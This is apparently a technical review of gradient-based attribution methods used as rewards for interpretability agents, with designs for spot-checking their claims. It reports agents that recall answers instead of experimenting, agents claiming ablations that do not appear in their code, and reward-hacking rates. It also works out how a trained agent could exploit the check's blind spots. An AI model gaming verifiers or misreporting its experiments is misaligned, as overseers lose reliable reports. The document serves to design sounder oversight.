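The agent may have recalled some of its answers instead of deriving them from experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed many of the heads and their functions from memory. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one. The researchers then mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled copies. Its accuracy hardly fell until the scrambled part exceeded 70% of the mixture, and then it dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the results, but it could have tolerated so much noise either because it remembered the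 answers or because it could still recover the pattern.

A gradient check would reduce the reward for memorised answers only where they disagree with the gradient estimates. For example, Claude would get too little credit for head 4.11, which is on the list it recalled, but it would get full credit for recalling a head with an accurate estimate, without investigating.

Published explanations can be wrong too. One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that, across 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. They therefore proposed a check that does not use published explanations. It swaps the weights of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change. If an agent has correctly grouped heads by function, swapping two heads in the same group should change the predictions little.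 The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter groups.

They suggest using this score to select the best of several runs. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 and the best scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published grouping. The higher score does not establish that the agent understood the circuit better than the experts did. The score's rank correlation with published groupings was a moderate 0.51 on this circuit but only 0.03 on name completion in Pythia-160M. Selecting the highest-scoring run may therefore favor a grouping that scores well without being more accurate, even though each exchange is a real intervention.

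### Failures in the validation step

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* avoids most of the memory problem by using 84 small transformers that researchers built to implement known programs, with 163 components whose roles are known. The paper's agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. With the best of four language models on each measure, HyVE assigned 79% of components the correct role out of five and described 83% of the tasks correctly.

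The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most failures came in later steps. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, which human raters scored 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 1.24 on test design, but 93% of its code ran. If HyVE ran out of attempts without a supported hypothesis, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation. A reward based only on the final text would score this guess the same way as a tested result.

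Such a reward would also give little credit for testing. When the researchers removed the validation step, the share of tasks described correctly fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of 76.7% but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from examples without loading the model. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a more misleading problem, in which agents claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in their code. These examples come from a talk that does not report how often this happened.

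In a more realistic test, models had to describe the ten components of the circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some of these components look important under the logit lens, an easily computed measure of which word an intermediate activation favours, but intervening on them has little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it took such signals as evidence of causation. Gemini had no incentive to make this mistake, but a gradient reward would create one for any component whose effect the gradient overstates.

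The type of task may affect how often agents exploit a score. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models across 38 tasks. Without being instructed to, the models exploited the score in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow ones.

### Models trained on exact results

Researchers can train a model directly on the results of interventions instead of rewarding an agent's claims. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025) used real activation patching as the ground truth for one set of experiments. The researchers took factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of", divided the model's layers into four blocks, and replaced the activations in one block at one word with those from a similar statement. They recorded whether the model's most likely answer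 changed, and to what.

A copy of Qwen3-8B learned to predict these results for the original Qwen3-8B. It got the whole answer right in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without the training. Because this was supervised training on recorded answers, not reinforcement learning, the model had no opportunity to seek out prompts or components for which a check gives the wrong result. If the labels had come instead from gradient estimates, a model that learned them perfectly would reproduce their errors on saturated components, even with no incentive to exploit them.

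The same project trained models on automatically generated labels to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the ground truth was uncertain. On a test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, the trained Llama model scored 45.1 and the labels scored 43.3. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the labels. A model can therefore do slightly better than the imperfect labels it was trained on, presumably because random mistakes partly average out, though recurring ones do not.

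### What a gradient reward would have paid for

MechRL's results also suggest where a gradient reward would lead. Suppose the agent's penalty depended on the summed absolute gradient estimates of the edges it removes, instead of the measured loss of faithfulness. For any given circuit size, its best strategy would be to remove the edges with the smallest estimates, leaving those at the top of the gradient ranking. The agent with the exact reward equalled or beat that circuit on nine of ten behaviours.

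Khadka also compared the agent with two established searches. One tests edges exactly, and the other builds a circuit from the gradient estimates. The table shows how many edges each needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, and how many the agent kept in a circuit that met the same standard:

| Behaviour | Exact search | Search on gradient estimates | MechRL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
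| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Name completion | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

On the first two behaviours, the search using gradient estimates found circuits nearly as small as the exact search did, so a gradient reward might do little harm there. On the syllogisms, an agent that maximised the estimates within a limit of a few hundred edges would probably submit an unfaithful circuit and still score well.

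This is inferred from search results rather than observed in a trained agent. It also doesn't separate approximation errors from errors that arise because the effects of single edges don't add up. Training two agents in Khadka's set-up, one on gradient estimates and the other on the exact effect of each edge, could separate the two if everything else stayed the same. If one batched pass covers all prompt pairs, measuring the 3,000 shortlisted edges for each of the twelve training behaviours would take 36,000 passes, compared with about 600,000 for training the original agent.

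## More accurate approximations and the errors they leave

The query-key fix and GradDrop address only saturated attention and cancelling paths. More general methods average the slope along the patch, change the rules of the backward pass, or add a term for curvature. Each makes estimates more accurate in some tests. To serve as a reward, a method must also take less computation than the exact test, and its remaining errors must be hard for an agent to find.

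### Averaging the slope along the path

Integrated gradients uses the slopes at S points on the way from the clean activation to the contrasting one:

estimate = (average of grad M at S points between a and a + d) · d

As the number of points grows, the estimate converges on the exact effect for any smooth score, because the average slope times the distance equals the total change. In the gate example, using five evenly spaced points that include the clean activation but not the contrasting one changes the estimate for the move from 6 to −2 from −0.020 to −0.78, where the exact effect is −0.878. For the move from 0 to 8, the estimate changes from 2.0 to 0.70, where the exact effect is 0.50.

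This accuracy takes a lot of computation. The method must move each component alone to estimate its effect, so every component needs its own S forward and backward passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. The exact test needs only one forward pass per head. Integrated gradients for single heads therefore takes more than ten times as much computation as the measurement it approximates, so using it as a reward would save no computation.

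In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) reduced the computation this method needs by moving all components together. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. The method scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with about five times the computation of ordinary attribution patching. Across six tasks, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from ordinary estimates. It also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient of the divergence is no longer zero once the input has changed.

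But moving everything together estimates a different quantity. Suppose either of two heads can produce the right answer alone, so the output score is A + B − A × B, where A and B are the heads' values. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching one head changes nothing, while patching both lowers the score by 1. Ordinary attribution patching correctly gives each head an estimate of 0. Along the joint path, the slope for each head rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so with many points each head's estimate is −0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, a check based on the joint path would accept the false claim that patching the first head alone changes the output.

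In *EAP-GP*, Zhang and colleagues replace the straight path with one that follows the model's gradients and avoids flat regions. They report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods. However, integrated gradients already handles flat regions correctly if enough points fall on the steep part of the path, because the output does not change in flat regions and they should contribute almost nothing. *EAP-GP* multiplies the average slope along its curved path by the straight-line change in activation, so its estimate is not guaranteed to converge on the exact effect, however many steps it uses. Avoiding flat regions could also make the estimate too large.

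### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two other methods use the same number of passes as attribution patching (two forward and one backward) but change how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Edin and colleagues call their set of changes Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

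| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Holds the scaling factor fixed | Holds the scaling factor fixed |
| Attention weights | Holds them fixed | Calculates the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly |
| Activation function of a neuron | Treats the output as the input times a fixed factor | Uses the ordinary gradient |
| Products of two activations | Halves the gradient in gated neuron layers | Halves the gradient there and in both products inside attention |

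RelP is much more accurate than plain gradients where layer normalisation makes the gradient unreliable. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with exact patching on 100 name-completion prompts in eight models. For the outputs of neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Users also have to choose suitable rules for each type of model. RelP scores may also be more useful evidence for agents. When models gave no explanations, the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested predicted 79.7% of decisions correctly with RelP and 77.9% with plain gradients, although the confidence intervals overlap.

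The same rules can introduce new errors. The earlier model divides a two-number activation by its length and outputs the first number. For the patch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the exact effect is −1. Ordinary attribution patching estimates 0, while fixing the scaling factor at 1 gives the correct −1. For the patch from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the output stays at 1, so the exact effect is 0. Ordinary attribution patching gets this right, but fixing the scaling factor gives +1. An agent could therefore earn reward for claims about components that mostly lengthen the residual stream, even though layer normalisation then undoes the lengthening.

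Fixing the attention weights also blocks every path through queries and keys. In the earlier example of a head that attends to a name, replacing the key had an exact effect of −2.63, compared with a gradient estimate of −0.06 and a RelP estimate of exactly 0. The false claim that this key does not matter would therefore pass at any threshold. An earlier head that works only by directing a later head's attention would also appear irrelevant.

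GIM keeps those paths open for a different purpose, which is to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. Edin and colleagues cite Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who both shoot a prisoner. Preventing either shot alone would not save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death. The same problem arises when two positions in a text compensate for each other in attention. Edin and colleagues found 65 to 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

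The changes work well for their intended purpose. One score in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes recover a model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13 on this score, compared with 1.56 for the integrated gradients method of Hanna and colleagues and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients on a second score, which measures how closely circuits match the model's behaviour.

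For claims about single components, however, GIM is often worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang found that it increased the error on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. GIM did better on typical heads, reducing the median error in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. But an agent that claims importance would mostly write about the most important heads, so a developer who looked only at the median would overestimate how well GIM works as a reward.

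Halving the gradient can introduce errors outside the case it was designed for. When one activation feeds both the query and the key, halving corrects the estimated drop in the earlier example from 360 to the true 180. But when a component feeds only the query, the ordinary estimate of its effect on the attention score is already exact, so halving gives only half the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for components that contribute more to one factor than to the other.

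### Adding a term for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the slope changes along the patch:

corrected estimate = grad M(a) · d + ½ d · H · d

H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each number in the activation. The expression d · H · d measures the curvature of the score in the direction of the patch. Because M includes all later layers, this term captures the response of the rest of the network, which causes most of the error. It can be calculated without writing out the whole table:

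1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the program calculated it.
2. Multiply the gradient by d, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass on that number. This gives H · d, the Hessian-vector product.
4. Multiply the result by d and halve it.

The size of the correction also provides a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score R as the size of the new term divided by the size of the first estimate:

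R = |½ d · H · d| / |grad M(a) · d|

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. The suggested threshold of 0.3 flags an estimate if the correction would change it by more than 30%.

If the activation changes a lot, the curvature changes along the way, and a single correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, recalculates the gradient and the curvature term at the start of each step, and adds up the K estimated changes. Under Zhang and Wang's smoothness assumption, the largest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², so doubling K cuts it to a quarter.

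The gate example shows what each version can and cannot do:

| Activation moves | Exact effect | First estimate | R | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | 4.0 | −0.098 | −0.92 |
| from 0 to 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| from −2 to 6 | 0.878 | 0.84 | 3.0 | 3.40 | 0.91 |
| from −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 6.0 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

For the move from 6 to −2, R correctly flags the estimate, but one correction recovers only about a ninth of the effect because the curve is nearly straight at 6.

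The move from 0 to 8 is more worrying for a reward. The second derivative of the sigmoid is zero at 0, so the correction adds nothing and R is 0, which indicates a perfectly reliable estimate even though the estimate is four times the true value. A sigmoid gate is always steepest where its second derivative is zero, so R fails to flag the error at the point where a straight line can overshoot most. The gate is half open at that point, and an agent that chooses its own prompts could look for clean prompts that put it there.

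For the move from −2 to 6, the first estimate was about right by luck, but R still flags it, and the correction makes it almost four times too large. Five steps give a good estimate in all four cases.

### Gains in real models

Zhang and Wang's measure is again the relative error on the five most important heads. Integrated gradients here uses ten points and moves one head at a time.

| Model and task | First estimate | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
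|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2 small, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

Five steps remove most of the error on name completion in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, but less than a tenth of the error on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who validated the method on name completion and then used it to reward claims about factual recall would still have a very inaccurate check.

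One correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a change in activation too large for the Taylor series to approximate well, much like the example of the gate that moves from −2 to 6. Using five steps avoids the overshoot but only reduces the original error from 22.3% to 18.0%.

Using more points may not remove the remaining error. In the same test, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35, although in theory the error should approach zero as the number of points grows. This suggests that something other than the spacing of the points causes the remaining error, perhaps a difference in how the estimate and the exact test patch the model or a limit of numerical precision, but the cause is unclear.

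The correction improves the estimates for some heads more than others. For head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, it raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, about half the exact effect, and the rank from 27th to 12th. An agent that submitted the 26 heads with the largest estimates would now include this head, but a check with a threshold of 0.5 would still reject the true claim that the head matters.

The amount of computation depends on whether the program handles components separately or together. If it handles them separately, the correction takes two backward passes per component, and using five steps takes ten. The exact test takes one forward pass, so the correction saves no computation when checking a claim about a single head. Zhang and Wang also describe a version that handles every component with two backward passes per prompt. In their timing tests on GPT-2 small, correcting all edges took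 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary estimates.

But the shared calculation mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. In the example of two heads that can each produce the answer, it adds −0.5 to each head's estimate of 0. Those estimates were already right, so the correction makes them wrong, in the same way as the joint path does. In their work on exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues use random probes to estimate each component's own curvature from shared calculations, but these estimates are noisy.

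### How well the flag works

Zhang and Wang tested R on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether it identifies estimates that are off by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, R flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, missing about 18 per 1,000 components, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

R is more reliable for components with larger activation changes or larger effects. Zhang and Wang measured how often a bad estimate has a higher R than a good one, and found that this happened 70% of the time in the Pythia-410M test. When they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes or the smallest effects, it happened over 97% of the time in every model they tested.

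Calculating R already takes the Hessian-vector product, so a program that has R also has the single correction. The flag is therefore most useful for deciding which components to check with several steps or an exact test. If a developer simply rejects flagged claims, an agent loses reward for the many good estimates among them and keeps it for the bad ones that the flag misses. Those missed estimates were only 18 in 1,000 when components were picked without regard to their scores, but they could be a much larger share of the claims that an agent learns to submit.

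### When approximations disagree

Each refinement reduces some errors but shifts others, so a reward with a lower average error may still be exploitable. The published comparisons measure error on fixed sets of components, not on claims that an agent selected because they scored well. To test each refined approximation, a developer would have to let an agent search for high scores, measure the exact effects of the highest-scoring claims, and check whether the gap between the approximate and exact values grows as the search widens.

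Comparing several approximations can reveal some of the errors. For the gate that moves from 0 to 8, the first estimate is 2.0, but integrated gradients with five points gives 0.70. That disagreement is a good reason to run an exact test. Disagreement doesn't always mean the original estimate was wrong, though. In one case, a single correction changes an accurate estimate of 0.84 to 3.40.

Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence, because many of them share errors. RelP and GIM both hold the scaling factor of layer normalisation fixed, so both credit a component that only lengthens the residual stream. Integrated gradients along a joint path and the shared curvature calculation both credit heads that have a backup. On factual recall in three models, integrated gradients and the five-step correction left average errors of 32% to 64%, and the two methods' averages were within about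 half a percentage point of each other in each model. Two refined methods can therefore look equally good while both are far from the exact effects, although similar averages do not prove that they misjudge the same heads.

Averaging the methods doesn't solve this. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a combination of four sets of edge scores got the best results in a circuit-finding competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), three of the four sets came from variants of edge attribution patching. The fourth came from a method that learns which edges to remove, but that method started from one of the variants' scores. Combining the scores can even out errors that differ between the variants, but not errors they share.

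A stricter rule would score each claim with the estimate least favourable to it. This is the smallest estimate in magnitude if the agent says that a component matters, and the largest if it says that the component doesn't. For the key that directs a head's attention to a name, the ordinary estimate is −0.06 and RelP gives 0, but integrated gradients with five points gives −2.34, so the false claim that the key is irrelevant would fail. For the gate that moves from 0 to 8, a rule that compared only the ordinary estimate and integrated gradients with five points would use the smaller value, 0.70. The claim that the gate matters would then pass a threshold of 0.6, although the exact effect is only 0.50. Adding the five-step correction, which gives 0.52, would make the claim fail. An agent can still be rewarded for false claims when every approximation errs in the same direction, and a search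 for high scores would tend to find such claims.

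## Choosing which claims to re-test exactly

A developer cannot tell from a gradient check's own scores which of the claims it accepts are false. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier. They show that even a program that reads the complete training record, with every answer, score and gradient, cannot guarantee a correct verdict on any accepted answer, because the record would look the same whether that answer was right or wrong. This holds even if the program knows that some accepted answers are wrong.

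Developers of gradient checks are slightly better placed, because they can examine the model that a mechanism claim describes. If two approximations disagree, for example, that is some evidence of an error, but developers need exact tests to learn how far to trust it. A spot-check runs those tests on a sample of claims, and the errors it finds depend on how the developer draws the sample.

### How many errors a random sample finds

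The simplest rule gives every submitted claim the same chance of a re-test. If 5% of claims are false, the probability that n independent random re-tests all land on true claims is 0.95^n. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 re-tests have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

| Share of claims that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
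| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers don't depend on how many claims the agent has submitted. If 59 random checks find no false claim, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the claims are false.

A sample large enough to catch one error can still miss most of them. If 500 of 10,000 claims are false, 59 checks find about three, and the agent is still rewarded for roughly 497 others. Estimating the error rate also takes more checks than finding one error. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate has a margin of about ±2.5 percentage points with 300 checks and ±1.4 points with 1,000.

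The sample has to come from the claims the agent submitted. If the agent favours misjudged claims, an error rate measured on randomly chosen components would be too low.

### Testing the highest-scoring claims

If the reward grows with the gradient estimate, the most overstated claims tend to have the largest estimates and so receive the most reward. In the earlier example with concentrated errors, about five of 1,000 claims are overestimated by 5. Re-testing the ten largest estimates would catch nearly all of those five, while re-testing ten claims at random would have a 5% chance of catching any.

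This rule misses false claims that a component does not matter. A saturated key that directs a head's attention can have an estimate close to zero and so never get near the top of the list. Starting with the smallest estimates would help little, because most components really have almost no effect on a given behaviour. The few saturated ones would be hidden among thousands with equally small estimates.

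Re-testing only the highest-scoring claims also gives no estimate of the overall error rate, because these claims have the most room for overstatement and may be wrong far more often than the rest.

### Sampling small groups more heavily

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims state that an attention key does not matter, and 80 of those 200 are false because the attention is saturated. A random sample of 300 claims would include about six from this group. On average, two or three of the six would be false, but about 9% of the time the sample would contain none of the false claims.

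Stratified sampling divides the claims into groups and draws a set number from each. Checking 60 of the claims in the group of 200 would find about 24 false ones, enough to show that this kind of claim is unreliable. The errors measured so far suggest dividing the claims by kind, component type, depth in the model and size of estimate.

Combining all four divisions (three kinds of claim, four component types, three depths and three sizes) makes 108 groups, and 59 checks in each would take 6,372 re-tests. A developer who can't run that many has to pick the few groups in which errors seem most likely or would do the most harm.

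Unequal sampling distorts the overall error rate unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose each of 200 claims about keys has a 30% chance of a re-test, and each of the other 9,800 claims has a 3% chance. The developer tests 60 claims about keys and finds 24 false, then tests 294 others and finds 12 false. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 36 in 354, or 10.2%. To correct for the sampling, the developer divides each count of false claims by the probability of a re-test, which gives an estimated 24 / 0.30 = 80 false claims about keys and 12 / 0.03 = 400 others. The estimated error rate is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%.

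*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a refined version of this correction, in which people audit the verdicts of an automatic judge. Applied to mechanism claims, it starts from a prediction m of how likely each claim is to be false and calculates:

estimated error rate = average over all claims of [m + (t / φ) × (y − m)]

φ is the probability that the developer re-tests the claim, and t is 1 if the re-test happens and 0 if not. For a tested claim, y is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. Since t equals 1 with probability φ, each bracket averages m + (y − m) = y, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, though good predictions make it less noisy.

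The developer must fix each claim's probability of a re-test before the audit. This probability can be 1 for the highest-scoring claims, but it cannot be 0 for any claim. Very small probabilities make the estimate vary widely, because each false claim found at a probability of 1% counts as 100 false claims.

### Following warning signs

A claim can look suspicious before any exact test if two approximations disagree, the patch changes the activation by an unusual amount, or Zhang and Wang's reliability score flags the estimate. In their test on Pythia-410M, a developer who re-tested only flagged components would have found bad estimates more than twice as fast as one who re-tested a random sample.

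This advantage depends on the agent continuing to make flagged claims. If re-tests remove the reward only from flagged false claims, training favours false claims that aren't flagged. For example, the reliability score can be zero for a claim about a gate that starts half open. An audit that tests only flagged claims would then find fewer and fewer errors, whether or not the agent was making fewer.

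Warning signs are therefore best used to raise a claim's chance of a re-test, but claims without them should still have a chance well above zero.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

Claims that a component does not matter are the hardest to audit one at a time, because they are numerous and mostly true. Kramár and colleagues developed a diagnostic that tests many of them together. It works as follows:

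1. Rank the components by gradient estimate and set aside the top K for individual exact tests. They used K = 1,024.
2. Draw a prompt pair at random, and select each component with a small probability p, independently of the others. They tried 1% and 3%.
3. Patch all the selected components in a single run and record the change in the output score.
4. Repeat this many times with new random selections.
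5. For each component outside the top K, take the average change in the runs that patched it and subtract the average change in the runs that did not. The difference estimates the component's own effect, since the other components should be patched about equally often in both sets of runs.
6. Choose a threshold θ and test, for each of these components, whether the data rule out a true effect of size θ or more. The test statistic is (θ − size of the difference) / standard error.
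7. Find the smallest θ that the data rule out for every component at the chosen confidence level. This is the upper bound on the largest missed effect.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 components remain and the developer makes 10,000 runs with p = 3%. Each component is then patched in about 300 runs and left alone in about 9,700. If the score change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, the standard error of each difference is 0.5 × √(1/300 + 1/9,700) = 0.029.

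Even if no component has any effect, chance alone will make the largest of 100,000 differences about 4.5 standard errors, or 0.13. Adding another 2.3 standard errors for 99% confidence gives an upper bound of about 0.20 on each component's effect. The developer could accept any claim that one of these components has an effect no larger than 0.20. Testing each component separately on 100 prompt pairs would have taken 10 million patched runs.

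A bound of 0.20 is too loose to settle claims that use a threshold of 0.10. The developer can then either test the components with the largest differences individually or make more runs, though halving the bound takes about four times as many runs. Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic in one case where the estimates had missed a component with a large effect, and it found the component reasonably early. In another case, where the estimates had missed no large effect, the bound kept falling as they added runs.

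The bound applies to a component's average effect over the prompt pairs, so it does not rule out a large effect on a few of them. The statistical test also assumes that the score changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the changes and found that this was mostly true.

### Where interactions break the diagnostic

The diagnostic relies on the node additivity assumption, that the effects of components patched together simply add up. Kramár and colleagues worked out what happens if pairs of components also interact:

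expected estimate = true effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

Suppose patching a component alone changes the score by 0.30, but its interactions sum to −8. With p = 3%, the diagnostic's estimate is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, and the developer may wrongly clear the component. With p = 1%, the estimate rises to 0.22, but the developer needs three times as many runs to patch each component as many times as before.

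*ProxySPEX* (2025) gives some evidence that such interactions matter in practice. The researchers removed 5,000 random subsets of attention heads from a model that answered history questions, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. The model answered more questions correctly with the heads chosen by a method that fitted interactions than with those chosen by an additive method.

Backup heads are a clear case where additivity fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the three main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. Zeroing all three heads' outputs changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

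The diagnostic would hardly ever detect this. With p = 3%, only about one in 37,000 runs that patch a given backup head also patch all three main heads, so the diagnostic would probably measure a negligible effect for the backup. That result is correct for the claim that patching this head alone changes little, but it doesn't support the claim that a circuit without the backups is complete.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures how much a head's effect grows when the main heads are removed. It ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 65% for attribution patching. The method needs a list of main heads to remove, which an agent's claim about a circuit would supply.

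### Correcting estimates from a small exact sample

Exact tests can also improve the estimates that a developer leaves untested. Zhang and colleagues do this for all the neurons in one layer on a single prompt, with a budget of 256 exact tests:

1. Compute the gradient estimates for the whole layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups. Choose eight neurons at random from each group, which gives a pilot sample of 64.
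3. Test the pilot neurons exactly and calculate their approximation errors.
4. Add the median of these 64 errors to every untested estimate.
5. Spend the remaining 192 tests on the largest estimates outside the pilot, and replace those estimates with exact effects.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with spending the same running time on exact tests of only the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% lower for name completion, 20% lower for subject-verb agreement and 26% lower for factual recall. The reductions were 11–24% on a 14-billion-parameter model and 14–18% on a 32-billion-parameter one. A pilot of 32 neurons was enough for most of the reduction.

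Which claims the pilot tests matters more than how many it tests. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues spent all 256 tests on the largest estimates and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error measured in those tests. The shift raised the average error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the error for name completion and raised it by 80% for subject-verb agreement.

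The likely reason is that neurons with large estimates have unusual errors. If most estimates are too high by 0.01 but the largest are too high by 0.05, subtracting 0.05 from every estimate leaves most of them too low by 0.04, four times the original error. An audit that draws general conclusions from the highest-scoring claims makes the same mistake. The audited sample has to represent the claims the developer applies the result to.

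A plain random pilot worked about as well as the stratified one on Gemma-2-9B, as expected, since drawing equally from equal-sized groups gives much the same sample as drawing at random. Stratifying helps when the developer samples a small group at a higher rate than the others.

The correction removes only the part of the error that most neurons share. It barely reduces the error for a saturated neuron whose error is many times the median, so a false claim about that neuron would still pass. It also hardly affects claims about the top ten neurons, since exact tests of the largest estimates already found nearly all of them.

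### A budget for 10,000 claims

No single rule covers every kind of error, so a developer would combine several. Suppose a gradient check has accepted 10,000 claims and the developer can re-test 1,000 of them:

| Rule | Re-tests | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all claims | 300 | The overall error rate, within about 2.5 points if 5% are false | Most errors in small groups |
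| Random, within six chosen groups | 60 each, 360 in all | A 95% chance of finding an error in any of these groups where at least 5% of claims are false | Errors in groups the developer did not choose |
| Highest-scoring claims | 200 | Large overstatements | Understated components |
| Claims with warning signs | 140 | More errors per test than a random sample, at first | Errors without a known sign |

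The split is a judgement, and the developer should revise it based on the results. If 24 of the 60 claims checked about keys are false, the developer can re-test the other 140 or stop rewarding such claims on the gradient check alone. A false claim about one head is also a reason to re-score every other claim about that head.

A re-test on 100 prompt pairs in both patch directions takes 200 patched runs, so 1,000 re-tests take 200,000. Zhang and colleagues tested every neuron in a layer of Gemma-2-9B at about 4 to 9 milliseconds per neuron. At that speed, 1,000 re-tests would take 12 to 29 minutes, and re-testing all 10,000 claims would take two to five hours.

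A developer choosing between finished reports on a model of this size would therefore have time to test every claim. During training, however, with 64 behaviours per step, 16 reports on each behaviour and ten claims in each report, the agent submits about 10,000 claims at every step. Over 500 steps, testing all of them would take roughly 40 to 100 days on the same hardware, compared with four to ten days for a tenth of them. Larger models and longer prompts would increase these times.

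### What a sound re-test involves

An exact intervention can still confirm a misleading claim if the agent controls the conditions. The developer can prevent this with the following procedure:

1. Record each claim in a fixed form before the audit, with the components, the behaviour and the stated effect or threshold. The agent cannot revise it afterwards.
2. Choose the sample only after submission, using random numbers that the agent cannot predict. An agent that knew which claims would face an exact test could make just those claims carefully.
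3. Generate fresh prompt pairs for the behaviour, in case the agent picked unusual ones.
4. Use an output score that the agent did not choose, such as the logit difference with a wrong answer that the developer has fixed.
5. Patch in both directions.
6. If the claim is about a set of components, patch them together.

A re-test on fresh prompts also needs a margin for sampling error. If a component's effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.03, so a measured effect of 0.09 does not refute a claim that the true effect exceeds 0.10. The developer can leave such cases undecided or test them on more pairs.

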